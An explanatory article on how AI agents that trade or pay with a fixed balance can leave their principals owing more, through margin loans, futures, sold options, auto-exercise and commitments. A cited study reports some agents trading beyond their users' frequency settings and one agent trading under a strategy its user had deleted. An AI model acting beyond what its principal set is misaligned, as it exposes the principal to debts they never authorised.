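# How AI agents can take on liabilities larger than their cash budgets

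## How an agent with a fixed balance can owe more than it holds

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out through outside services. Many agents can now spend money. *SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that keeps assets or payment instruments over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each transaction, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges, payment networks and other agents. An agent's principal is the person or company that it acts for and that answers for its debts.

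A common way to limit the risk is to give the agent a fixed sum. When the US brokerage Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' agents in May, it told customers that an agent in a dedicated account "only has access to the funds you deposit into that account". Finder, a site that compares financial products, concludes that a mistake "can't drain your main portfolio". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offers agent wallets that let users cap spending per session, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Finder reports that Robinhood has about 200,000 agentic trading accounts, by the brokerage's own count.

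These statements concern what an agent can reach or spend. Many readers will infer that the principal can lose no more than the deposit, which assumes that money spent and money owed are the same. Sometimes they are, as when Robinhood's agents could at first place only "long" share orders, meaning that they bought shares to profit if the price rose. A share paid for in full can only fall to zero, so the deposit was a fair measure of the worst case.

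Finder reports that the agents can now trade options too, where a fixed balance is a less reliable limit on what the customer can owe. Robinhood tells customers in *What's margin investing?* that, once they are approved for options, settling one may require margin, or borrowing from the broker, even if they have switched margin investing off. Robinhood also discloses that certain complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, although Finder says that agents cannot yet place orders combining several options.

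### Spending and owing

Five terms help distinguish what an agent owes from what it holds. The balance is the money the principal lets the agent spend. An outflow is money that leaves the balance. A commitment is a binding promise to pay or deliver later, and making one need not cause an outflow. A contingent liability is a debt that arises only if some event happens. For example, an indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and it costs nothing until that party suffers a loss and makes a claim. Recourse is a creditor's right to claim more than the money or collateral posted.

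A fixed balance caps the principal's losses only if every creditor has agreed to have no recourse beyond the account. Without such an agreement, a creditor will look to the account first but can then pursue the principal for whatever is still owed.

The agent is software and cannot owe anything, so the debt falls on its principal where the law treats the agent's act as the principal's own. Robinhood tells customers in *Trading with your agent*, "You are ultimately responsible for the trades your AI agent places". Finder read the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull for an article carried by Boston 25 News, and found that all five put the risk of an agent's error on the customer. It advised funding a dedicated account with money one can afford to lose entirely. That advice is sound for shares bought outright, but for anything that can leave a debt, customers also have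 to consider how much they could afford to owe.

An agent's balance is also not always separate from other funds. Mao and colleagues use "digital wallet" to cover delegated payment credentials as well as stored money, and an agent with such credentials may be drawing on someone's ordinary account. According to the Finder review, Webull connects agents directly to the customer's primary brokerage account and describes no separate sub-account. The weaknesses of such an arrangement are fairly obvious, but a principal can also end up owing more than the agent's balance when that balance really is fixed.

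### Lobstar Wilde: a large loss that left no debt

A fixed balance does limit how much an agent can give away, as the best-known accident with an agent's wallet shows. According to ForkLog (2026), the developer Nick Pash gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000 on February 20, 2026. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR in its honour and gave it five per cent of the supply. Two days later a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, the Solana network's cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him all of its LOBSTAR, then posted that it had given away "my entire holdings", which it valued at a quarter of a million dollars.

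Pash, posting as pashpashpash, explained the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and he had to start a new one. The agent reread its old logs and recovered its habit of tipping beggars, but not the fact that it already owned a large stock of the token. It bought about $300 worth, checked the wallet only afterward, and mistook all 52 million tokens there for the ones it had just bought. ForkLog also reports an X user's guess that the agent misread a raw figure and was off by a factor of a thousand. Pash had the logs, and his account is more detailed.

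The size of the loss depends on the price used to value the tokens. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000. ForkLog reports that the recipient sold the tokens for about $40,000, because the market was thin and his sale pushed the price down, and that the same tokens were later worth about $440,000. By Pash's figure or the agent's, the loss was several times the $50,000 deposit. The deposit did not limit the loss even in this case, because other people had added to the wallet.

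The loss, however, could not exceed what the wallet held. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, list the episode among the mishaps of agents with cryptocurrency and stress that nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction. The mistake was therefore permanent, but it gave the recipient no claim on Pash for anything more. Pash mentions no debt, and fees from the trading that the mistake attracted soon brought the wallet above $300,000.

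### Adding up total exposure

Suppose an agent has a sealed balance of $5,000 and a payment cap that blocks any payment that would bring its total outflow above $5,000. If both work perfectly, the agent cannot pay out more than $5,000, however badly it misreads its instructions.

An agent's principal needs to know the total exposure, which is the most the principal could lose or owe through what the agent has already done. Total exposure is the sum of six parts.

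**Total exposure = money paid + bills due + usage not yet billed + remaining committed payments (or the cheapest way out) + worst loss on open positions beyond the margin posted + contingent liabilities**

Margin here is money posted as security for a loan or a derivatives position. Suppose the agent has had a busy week. The figures are invented but not unusual.

| Part of the sum | What the agent has done | Amount |
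|---|---|---|
| Money paid | Paid $400 for the first month of a software contract and posted $1,000 as margin | $1,400 |
| Bills due | Ordered goods on an invoice payable in 30 days | $1,500 |
| Usage not yet billed | Run computing jobs that the provider will charge for at the end of the month | $700 |
| Remaining committed payments, or the cheapest way out | Left 11 months of the software contract to run, with an exit fee of $2,000 | $2,000 |
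| Worst loss beyond margin | Opened a position that could lose $4,000 in all | $3,000 |
| Contingent liabilities | Accepted an indemnity with a ceiling of $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total exposure** | | **$18,600** |

The agent has paid out $1,400 and has $3,600 left, and none of its actions have triggered the cap. Yet if everything went wrong, the principal would have to find $13,600 from elsewhere. Even without the indemnity, which may well cost nothing, total exposure is $8,600.

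When the agent pays the $1,500 invoice, $1,500 moves from bills due to money paid, and the total of the two does not change. The total rose when the agent placed the order. A payment-time control, a check made just before money leaves, therefore comes too late to affect the total, and if it blocks the payment, the supplier still has a valid invoice. Most of the rules that wallet providers offer are payment-time controls. Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, lets principals cap how much USDC and EURC an agent's wallet moves. The custody firm Fireblocks has an even weaker check in its payment tool, which confirms only that the wallet holds enough to cover a payment. Fireblocks warns in *x402 agent spending controls* that this "is not a spending limit".

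The software contract adds $2,000 to the sum, because the principal can end it for that amount instead of making the remaining 11 payments of $400, which total $4,400. The lower figure is right only while the exit remains open and somebody is watching closely enough to use it. If the contract had no exit, or if nobody knew that the agent had signed it, the correct figure would be $4,400.

Margin is the item people are most likely to count twice. The $1,000 the agent posted is already in the sum as money paid. If the position loses the full $4,000, the margin covers the first $1,000 and the principal owes the other $3,000. Adding the whole $4,000 to the margin would give $5,000, which is more than the position can lose. If *W* is the worst loss and *M* is the margin, the extra entry is *W* − *M*, or zero if the margin covers the whole loss. If the worst loss were only $600, then $400 of the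 margin would be certain to come back, so only $600 of it should count as money paid. In both cases the position adds *W* to the total. This assumes that the broker has recourse. If it has none, the loss stops at the margin.

Total exposure is a worst case, and a principal may also want to know the likely loss. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) estimates something closer to this, the loss expected to remain after cancellations, refunds and other recoveries. It simulates fifty purchasing agents at a company willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it may buy. When a supplier's price alert gave all fifty a reason to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the combined loss exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With ten agents the loss stayed within the company's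 limit, and with a thousand it was 48 times the limit.

The simulation rests on assumed parameters, and its multiples describe losses after recovery. Mohammadi assumes that three quarters of an order's value is recovered on average, so the orders behind the average overshoot would total roughly $2.4 million. He studies fleets, but a single agent that makes fifty small commitments produces the same kind of total, and a check applied to each commitment separately will pass them all.

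### Fixed, limited and unlimited liabilities

Mohammadi also points out that a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract cause very different losses, so a company learns little by counting each as one action. It is more useful to distinguish an agent's debts by how much anyone can know about the amount on the day the agent commits.

The total owed under a subscription is fixed in advance. Twelve months at $400 is $4,800, which the principal, or a program acting for the principal, can calculate before the agent accepts. The total is easy to overlook because the first payment is small, but the principal can cover it by setting aside $4,800 of the budget at signing.

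Metered use under a quota has a known maximum charge, but the final bill isn't known until the month ends. Suppose a provider charges $2 a unit and cuts the agent off at 1,000 units a month. The bill could be anything from nothing to $2,000, so total exposure before the work starts is $2,000. As the month goes on, the charge for units already used becomes a debt, and the rest of the $2,000 remains a possible charge. This maximum holds only if the provider stops the service at the quota. If the provider just emails the principal at that point, the bill can exceed $2,000.

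A call option gives its buyer the right to buy something at a price agreed now. If an agent sells a call on 100 shares at $100 each without owning the shares, and they rise to $300, it has to buy them at $300 and deliver them at $100, losing $20,000 before counting the fee it received for the option. At $500 the loss is $40,000. Because a share price has no maximum, the agent's total exposure has no upper limit while the position is open.

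An uncapped indemnity can also leave an agent owing more than it holds, and so can a promise to deliver something it does not have. The cost of keeping such a promise can rise quickly. If Lobstar Wilde had sold its 52 million tokens for delivery the following week before giving them away by mistake, Pash would have had to buy the same number back at the market price. The recipient sold the tokens for about $40,000, and they were soon worth about $440,000.

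## Borrowing to trade: margin loans and leveraged futures

An agent that borrows to buy shares can lose the lender's money as well as its own balance, and its principal then has to repay the lender.

An agent can take a margin loan, in which a broker lends it part of the price of shares, or trade futures, in which a small deposit supports a much larger position without a loan. In both cases, leverage is the size of the position divided by the agent's own money behind it. An agent with $5,000 behind a $10,000 position has leverage of 2.

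### How a margin loan turns into a debt

Suppose the agent with the $5,000 balance has an ordinary US margin account. It buys $10,000 of one company's stock, paying $5,000 itself and borrowing the other $5,000 from the broker, which keeps the shares as collateral. Only $5,000 has left the balance, so the payment cap doesn't block the trade. The principal now owes the broker $5,000 plus interest, whatever happens to the shares.

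The initial requirement is the part of the purchase price that the customer must put up. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation T it is 50% for most stocks, so the agent has borrowed as much as it can. After the purchase, a maintenance requirement sets the minimum percentage of the position's current value that must be the customer's equity, meaning the value minus the loan. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, sets this minimum at 25% for shares a customer has bought, and brokers often require more.

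Equity is the value of the stock minus the loan. If the stock is worth *V*, the account meets the 25% requirement as long as *V* − 5,000 is at least 0.25*V*. The lowest permitted value is therefore 5,000 / 0.75, or $6,667, which the stock reaches after falling by a third.

| Fall in the stock | Stock worth | Equity | Equity required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | No action |
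| 20% | $8,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | No action |
| 33.3% | $6,667 | $1,667 | $1,667 | Any further fall brings a margin call |
| 40% | $6,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | Account is $500 short |
| 50% | $5,000 | $0 | $1,250 | A sale just repays the loan |
| 60% | $4,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 | A sale leaves a debt of $1,000 |

A margin call is the broker's demand that the customer make up the shortfall. When the stock is worth $6,000, the principal can deposit $500, or the broker can sell $2,000 of the stock and use the proceeds to pay down the loan. The sale has to be four times the shortfall because selling a dollar of stock lowers the required equity by only 25 cents.

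A broker can sell a US margin customer's securities without contacting the customer first, and must warn of this in its risk disclosure. Even if the broker does make a margin call, an agent that has put its whole balance into the trade has no money left to meet it, so the principal has to notice the call in time. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which set terms for employees who tested its in-app agent before release, counted a notice as received once Robinhood had sent or posted it, even if the customer never opened it.

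If the broker sells while the stock is worth between $5,000 and $6,667, the sale repays the loan and the agent's loss stays within its balance. But if the company announces a failed drug trial after the market closes, the stock might open 60% lower. The broker could then get only $4,000 for the shares, and it could claim the remaining $1,000 of the loan from the principal.

This position adds $10,000 to the total-exposure sum (the $5,000 already paid plus the $5,000 loan), because the stock could in principle fall to zero. The same loan is much more dangerous when it buys shares in a small drug company, which might lose 60% of their value overnight, than when it buys a broad index fund, which is very unlikely to.

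### The 2026 change to US intraday rules

For nearly 25 years, US rules made it hard for small accounts to day trade with borrowed money. A customer who bought and sold the same security within a day four or more times in five business days generally became a "pattern day trader" and needed at least $25,000 in the account. FINRA (2026) abolished both the label and the minimum on June 4, although brokers have until October 20, 2027 to switch. At a broker that has switched, an agent with $5,000 can now repeatedly open and close leveraged positions within a day.

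The new rule concerns the size of the positions. For each day on which a customer makes a trade that raises the account's margin requirement, the broker must calculate the intraday margin deficit, which is broadly the largest amount by which the required margin exceeds the account's equity after any such trade. FINRA designed the rule to let brokers monitor accounts in real time and block trades that would create a deficit, but it does not require them to. A broker may instead make a single calculation, and may treat money deposited in the afternoon as if it had arrived at the start of the day. An agent that trades every few minutes could run a shortfall for hours before such a broker found out.

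Customers must cover a deficit as promptly as possible. If a customer makes a practice of not doing so and leaves a deficit uncovered for five business days, the broker must stop the account from adding to its borrowing or short positions for 90 days or until the customer covers the deficit. Deficits of up to 5% of the account's equity or $1,000, whichever is less, do not count toward such a practice, so the allowance for an account with $5,000 of equity is $250. The freeze does not reduce losses the agent has already made, and the ordinary maintenance requirement still applies.

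### Perpetual futures and the liquidation price

A perpetual future is a contract that tracks the price of an asset such as bitcoin without ownership of the asset. Robinhood's *About perpetual futures* explains that the contract has no expiry date and that a trader can hold it for as long as the account meets the margin requirements. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. To keep the contract's price close to the asset's, one side regularly makes funding payments to the other. Longs generally pay shorts when the contract's price is above the asset's, and shorts pay longs when it is below.

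With leverage of 5, the agent's $5,000 supports a $25,000 position. Robinhood's European customers can use leverage of up to 10, according to Reuters' *Robinhood expands perpetual futures offering in Europe, plans crypto launch in UK*. At that maximum, the same $5,000 would support a $50,000 position.

How much of a balance is at risk depends on how the venue treats margin. With isolated margin, only a fixed sum set aside by the trader supports a position. With cross margin, all the free money in the trading account supports every cross position. Suppose an agent has $5,000 in its account and puts $1,000 of isolated margin behind a $5,000 position. A 20% fall uses up the $1,000 but leaves the other $4,000 in the account untouched. With cross margin, the position could survive a much larger fall by drawing on the $4,000, but any other losing cross position would draw on that money too.

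Money can also move from isolated margin to cross margin. Robinhood explains that any deposit for perpetual futures in its wallet app immediately becomes part of the cross margin. Closing a position returns its margin to the trading balance, where it immediately supports any open cross positions. An agent that closes a safe isolated position may therefore increase the amount its cross positions can lose.

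Liquidation is the forced closing of a position when its margin runs low. To find the price that triggers it for a long position, suppose a trader buys *Q* units at an entry price *P*, with leverage *L* and isolated margin. The trader posts *PQ*/*L* as margin. If the price moves to *p*, the trader gains or loses *Q*(*p* − *P*), so the remaining margin is *PQ*/*L* + *Q*(*p* − *P*).

The venue requires the remaining margin to be at least a fraction *m*, the maintenance rate, of the position's current value *pQ*. Liquidation therefore begins when

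*PQ*/*L* + *Q*(*p* − *P*) = *mpQ*

Dividing by *Q* and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 − *m*) = *P*(1 − 1/*L*), and so

**Liquidation price = *P*(1 − 1/*L*) / (1 − *m*)**

The margin runs out at *P*(1 − 1/*L*), which traders call the bankruptcy price. For a position opened at $100 with a 2% maintenance rate, the two prices are as follows.

| Leverage | Liquidation price | Fall that triggers liquidation | Bankruptcy price |
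|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $51.02 | 49.0% | $50 |
| 5 | $81.63 | 18.4% | $80 |
| 10 | $91.84 | 8.2% | $90 |
| 20 | $96.94 | 3.1% | $95 |

The same formula applies to the stock loan. With leverage of 2 and a maintenance rate of 25%, the liquidation price is two thirds of the entry price, so $10,000 of stock reaches its limit when its value falls to $6,667.

The formula leaves out fees and funding. Funding paid out of the margin reduces it even when the price doesn't change, so the liquidation price gradually rises. For a short position the signs change, so the liquidation price is *P*(1 + 1/*L*) / (1 + *m*), and the possible loss has no upper limit.

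### When nobody can close the position in time

At leverage of 5, the venue has to close the position between $81.63 and $80 for the margin to cover the whole loss. Suppose the agent has put up all $5,000 as margin for a $25,000 position. If the venue closes it at the liquidation price, the agent loses about $4,590. If the price drops straight to $70 before the position closes, the agent loses $7,500, which is $2,500 more than it had. The loss beyond the margin is the position's size multiplied by (*f* − 1/*L*), where *f* is the fractional fall in price by the time the position closes.

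An AI agent's speed does not help it limit losses while the market is closed. The exchange Kalshi began offering perpetual futures on the shares of four companies on November 3, 2026, with leverage of up to 4.9 times, according to An0n's *U.S. regulators clear crypto-style stock futures for the first time* (2026), a post on the news site NewsBreak. These contracts have scheduled trading hours, and news can move the underlying shares while customers cannot close their positions. At 4.9 times leverage, the margin is about 20% of the position, so a 30% fall before reopening would lose the trader nearly 1.5 times the margin posted.

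On April 20, 2020, the May futures contract for US crude oil settled at minus $37.63 a barrel, down from $18.27 on the previous trading day. Demand had collapsed during the pandemic, storage was filling up, and anyone still holding the contract at expiry would have had to take delivery of the oil, so holders paid others to take their contracts. Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, so a trader who was long one contract lost $55,900 in a day. Even a trader who had posted the full $18,270 as margin, and so had no leverage, would have lost all of it and owed another $37,630.

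The software at Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, could not handle negative prices. Bloomberg reported that one customer, Syed Shah, started the day with $77,000 and bought 212 contracts at what his screen showed as one cent a barrel. The real price was already below zero, and by midnight he owed the broker $9 million. A broker has to pay the clearing house whether or not its customers can pay, and the next day Interactive Brokers announced a provisional loss of $88 million. The loss later rose to about $104 million as the broker compensated customers.

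An agent using the broker's prices would have seen the same price of one cent. If it had assumed that prices cannot go below zero, it would have calculated a maximum loss of $2,120 on the 212 contracts, but the loss at the settlement price was nearly $8 million.

### Who pays when the margin runs out

A broker with recourse can claim the shortfall from the principal. Under negative-balance protection, the broker must write off any negative balance in the customer's account. The European Union's markets regulator imposed this protection in 2018 for retail customers trading contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on a price, settled in cash. The UK adopted its own permanent rules in 2019. With this protection, the agent whose $25,000 position fell by 30% would lose its $5,000 and the broker would absorb the other $2,500.

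The protection covers the account as a whole, so one bad position can still use up all the money in it. It is for retail customers, and a company whose broker classes it as a professional client may not get it. US futures customers generally have no equivalent, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, has long barred futures brokers from promising to limit a customer's losses.

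Many crypto venues identify traders only by wallet address and have no practical way to collect a debt. They usually keep an insurance fund to cover losses beyond a trader's margin. If the fund runs out, they can use auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side to cover the shortfall. Suppose a long position's margin is used up at $80, its bankruptcy price, and the market has fallen to $70. The venue can match it with a short position and close both at $80. The long trader owes nothing more, and the short trader loses the last $10 of profit.

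Auto-deleveraging can leave an agent exposed even when its futures position was winning. Suppose an agent owns bitcoin and holds a short perpetual future to offset changes in its price. If the venue closes the short position during a crash, the agent still owns the bitcoin but has lost its hedge. Hyperliquid, a large venue for perpetual futures, used auto-deleveraging during the crypto crash of October 10, 2025.

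Higher leverage therefore does not always mean a larger possible debt. An agent with leverage of 5 on a venue without recourse can lose its account balance quickly but cannot owe anything beyond it, while a margin loan for stocks from a US broker can leave the principal in debt at leverage of 2.

### How trading agents have used leverage

The best evidence on what agents do with leverage comes from a platform where users create agents to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,400 positions that the agents closed between June 8 and July 24, 2026. The researchers belong to DX Research Group, which runs the platform, but their results are unfavorable to it. The agents lost money overall and won less often than a sample of Hyperliquid's retail traders.

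Most of the accounts were simulated, starting with $10,000 of pretend money and trading at live prices. A small number of users also had real money at stake. The simulation left out funding payments and the worse prices that a large order gets in a thin market. It also liquidated positions later than Hyperliquid would have, so the researchers expect real liquidations to cost more.

Unlike a careful trader, the agents did not use less leverage when prices were moving more. This comparison is based on sorting their positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving in the 24 hours before the trade.

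| Price volatility at entry | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Median position | Positions liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% |
| Highest | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% |

With the simulation's maintenance rate of 0.4%, the liquidation formula implies that a long position with leverage of 5 would be liquidated after a fall of about 19.7%. If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move was about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile. The fall needed to trigger liquidation was therefore about 13 times a typical daily move in the calmest group, but only a little more than twice one in the most volatile.

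Only 205 of the 6,400 positions (about 3%) ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the gross loss. A principal would therefore learn very little about agents like these from their average loss.

Leverage depended mostly on how users set up their agents. Each step on the risk-tolerance slider raised leverage by about 0.4, and agents closely followed any leverage figure in their users' written instructions. Agents that followed price momentum and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum held roughly 11% of the positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting opened 411 positions and had no liquidations.

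However, agents often traded far more frequently than that slider's limit when the written instructions pushed them to. Barton and colleagues also found that one agent had opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted.

The platform tried requiring agents to calculate how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position. Agents stated the distance in 45% of cases but still chose the same size of position. Liquidation followed in 5.8% of the cases where they stated it and 1.2% of the cases where they did not. The researchers attribute this difference to agents' tendency to state the distance when they are already planning an aggressive trade. Because the platform did not choose at random which agents would state it, the figures do not show that doing the calculation made anything worse. They do suggest that asking an agent to calculate its risk is a poor substitute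 for limiting its leverage.

Automatic exits worked better. The researchers estimate that closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position's size. About 60% of that improvement would have come from positions that ended in liquidation. None of the exit rules they tested made the agents profitable. The exits also depended on the platform accepting a separate order after the agent opened the position, and in one 48-hour period a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without an exit order.

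Liquidations were hard to predict. In a preliminary test, a model that flagged the riskiest-looking tenth of orders caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, and about eight in nine of its warnings were false alarms. The study's data also cannot be used to estimate the rate at which agents run up debts, because every position had isolated margin and most of the money was simulated.

Human traders lose money on Hyperliquid too. Stanford and Columbia researchers estimated that retail users lost about $1.1 billion there between March 2025 and June 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *Perpetual Futures Head to US Shores* (2026).

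### Which brokers let agents borrow

At the brokerage Public, agents can borrow on margin by default if the customer's account has margin investing enabled, according to Public's help page *Agents*. The customer can switch margin off for each agent, but someone who enabled it years ago for another purpose may not think to do so.

The brokerage Public tells customers that an agent checks its buying power before placing an order, and promises "No surprise margin calls, no overdrafts." The check should stop an agent from ordering more than the account can support. But in a margin account, buying power normally includes money the broker will lend, so an agent with $5,000 could pass the check with an order for $10,000 of stock. The check can't rule out a margin call, because that happens when the price falls after the purchase.

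Robinhood's position is less clear. Its *Agentic Trading overview* and its product page for in-app agents, *Put institutional power to work*, don't mention margin. Robinhood does promise that an agent can use only the deposited funds, which might rule out borrowing.

The only explicit terms on margin are those for the employees who tested Robinhood's in-app agent. The terms allowed for the possibility that employees would use a margin account for the agent, and warned them of "the potential to lose more than your initial investment". These terms applied to a pre-release version and may not match what customers get, so customers should check the type of account before connecting an agent. Borrowing is common at the brokerage. Robinhood (2026) reported that customers' margin balances were $22.9 billion at the end of October, 39% more than a year earlier.

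Robinhood (2026) also announced in September that it would offer perpetual futures to eligible US customers. TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) gives a maximum leverage of 10 for Bitcoin and Ether. On November 20, BigGo Finance still described the product as planned. According to Finder, Robinhood's agents cannot yet trade any futures. Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reported that the company said in May that support for futures was "coming soon", but it did not say whether that included perpetual futures. If it does, an agent could use $5,000 to open a $50,000 position, and if the position fell 15% before anyone closed it, the loss would be $7,500.

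Webull, which connects agents to the customer's main brokerage account, already lets them trade futures, Finder reports.

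## Options: positions that pay cash now and can cost more later

An agent that sells an option is paid immediately and takes on a liability that may turn out to be much larger than that payment. The agent doesn't have to borrow, so a principal who has ruled out loans can still end up in debt.

### What buyers and sellers of options can lose

A call gives its buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike. A put gives its buyer the right to sell at the strike. The buyer pays the seller a premium, which the seller keeps whatever happens. US brokers quote the premium per share, and a standard contract usually covers 100 shares, according to the brokerage Charles Schwab. A call on 100 shares quoted at $2 therefore costs $200.

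A buyer who uses this right exercises the option. The clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, then assigns the obligation to someone who has sold the same option. The seller can't refuse the assignment or choose its date, and buyers of US options on individual stocks can exercise them on any trading day until they expire.

A buyer who never exercises can lose only the premium. The seller of a put may have to buy the shares at the strike, and loses most if they become worthless. The seller of an uncovered call doesn't own the underlying shares, and may have to buy them at whatever price the market has reached. The results below use *S* for the share price at expiry, *K* for the strike, *p* for the premium per share and *N* for the number of shares.

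| Position | Profit or loss at expiry | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bought call | *N* × (max(*S* − *K*, 0) − *p*) | *Np* |
| Bought put | *N* × (max(*K* − *S*, 0) − *p*) | *Np* |
| Sold put | *N* × (*p* − max(*K* − *S*, 0)) | *N*(*K* − *p*) |
| Uncovered call | *N* × (*p* − max(*S* − *K*, 0)) | No limit |

### Five calls sold for $1,000

Suppose a stock trades at $48, and the agent with the $5,000 balance sells five calls on it with a $50 strike price, for a premium of $2 a share. The agent receives $1,000, which raises its balance to $6,000.

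The broker requires margin against the calls. FINRA's standard formula for an uncovered call on a stock starts with the option's current value, adds 20% of the value of the shares, and subtracts any amount by which the strike exceeds the share price. Here that is $1,000 + $4,800 − $1,000, or $4,800. The minimum is the option's value plus 10% of the value of the shares, or $3,400 here. The premium counts toward the margin, so the agent needs only $3,800 of its own money. Brokers can ask for more, and many approve uncovered calls only for experienced customers with much larger accounts.

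The margin stays in the account, so the trade has caused no outflow. The result depends on the share price when the calls expire.

| Share price at expiry | Cost of meeting the calls | Profit or loss | Balance afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 or less | $0 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| $52 | $1,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| $62 | $6,000 | −$5,000 | $0 |
| $70 | $10,000 | −$9,000 | −$4,000 |
| $90 | $20,000 | −$19,000 | −$14,000 |

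The balance runs out when the price reaches $62, 29% above the starting price. At $90, the agent has lost $19,000, and the principal owes the broker $14,000.

If the stock rises gradually, the broker will probably step in long before that. If the shares reached $50 and the calls traded at $3, the margin requirement would be $6,500, more than the account holds. The broker could then demand more money or buy the calls back at a modest loss. But if another company announces a takeover bid overnight and the stock opens at $90, the broker cannot buy the calls back at a lower price first.

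### Why a rising balance is misleading

A payment cap doesn't stop the agent from selling the calls, because the agent receives money in the sale. If the cap applies to net spending, the sale lets the agent spend another $1,000. Setting aside budget for the worst case doesn't help either, because the potential loss on an uncovered call is unlimited.

A per-trade limit might work, depending on how it measures size. The agent's trade is worth $1,000 by the premium and $24,000 by the value of the shares. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026), Coinbase introduced a per-trade limit in November, along with a cap on trading over 24 hours and an "auto-stop" that halts the agent's trading once the portfolio has fallen by a chosen percentage. For an agent that had sold calls, an auto-stop would trigger only after the price had jumped, and it would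 also keep the agent from buying the calls back. Coinbase also plans to let customers switch off whole product categories, including derivatives, which would be much more useful here because it would prevent the sale.

The agent's trading record can also mislead. The five calls make money unless the stock rises above $52, so a series of such trades may look excellent for months, but one loss of $19,000 would cancel 19 wins of $1,000. Robinhood's *Placing an options trade* describes a "chance of profit" the app displays for each option. An agent that picked trades by that figure alone would tend to favor frequent small gains, with no information about how large the occasional loss could be.

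### How a $1,000 purchase can require $25,000

Buying options is safer, but the buyer can lose more than the premium if the option is exercised. Unless the broker instructs it not to, the US clearing house automatically exercises stock options that are at least one cent in the money at expiry, meaning that the exercise price is better than the market price by at least one cent.

Suppose the agent buys the five $50 calls for $1,000 instead of selling them, and the stock closes at $52 on the Friday they expire. The agent could sell the calls that afternoon for about what it paid. If it doesn't, the calls are exercised and it must buy 500 shares for $25,000 when it has $4,000 left. If the broker lends the other $21,000, the agent owns $26,000 of stock with $5,000 of equity, or 19%, which is already below FINRA's 25% minimum. If the stock opens at $40 on Monday, the shares are worth $20,000,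 and the principal still owes the broker $1,000 after selling them.

A bought put can be worse if the agent exercises it without owning the shares. The agent then has to borrow shares to deliver, and the cost of buying shares to return to the lender has no upper limit.

Automatic exercise requires no order from the agent. By default, Robinhood's in-app agents ask the customer to approve each trade before placing it, but the customer can approve the $1,000 purchase and never be asked about the $25,000 purchase that automatic exercise triggers. An agent that loses track of what it owns, as Lobstar Wilde did, could easily miss an expiry date.

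### When one half of a spread disappears

A spread combines an option the agent has sold with one it has bought. Suppose the agent sells the five $50 calls for $2 a share and buys five calls with a strike of $55 for $0.80 a share, receiving a net $600. If the stock jumps to $90, the agent has to deliver 500 shares at $50 but can buy them at $55, so it loses $2,500 on the shares. After subtracting the $600 premium, its total loss is $1,900, which its balance easily covers.

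The limit holds only while the agent has both halves of the position. Suppose the buyers of the $50 calls exercise early, most likely just before the stock stops carrying the right to a coming dividend. The agent delivers 500 borrowed shares and receives $25,000. It now owes the shares and probably the dividend, which at $1 a share would add $500 to the loss.

The $55 calls still limit what the agent would have to pay for the shares, but only until the calls expire or the agent sells them. The account shows $30,600 in cash and five calls that no longer seem to be part of any strategy. An agent that looked only at the cash might sell the calls and lose this protection.

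A spread can also stop limiting the agent's loss at expiry. If the stock closes at $53, the agent is assigned on the $50 calls it sold, while the $55 calls it bought expire worthless. It then owes 500 shares over the weekend, with no cap on what it may have to pay for them. If the stock opens at $70 on Monday, the shares cost $35,000, but the agent received only $25,000 from the assignment. After the premium, the loss is $9,400, nearly five times the supposed maximum.

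Robinhood describes spreads as "limited risk" but also warns about losses on complex options strategies. Both statements can be true of the same spread, depending on whether both halves of the position remain open.

### When brokers cannot close a position in time

Brokers commonly reserve the right to close options that a customer couldn't afford to settle, usually in the last hours of trading on the expiry day. A broker can also tell the clearing house not to exercise a bought option. In the example of the five bought calls, either step would spare the principal the $25,000 purchase. But brokers generally don't promise to intervene, and sometimes they can't.

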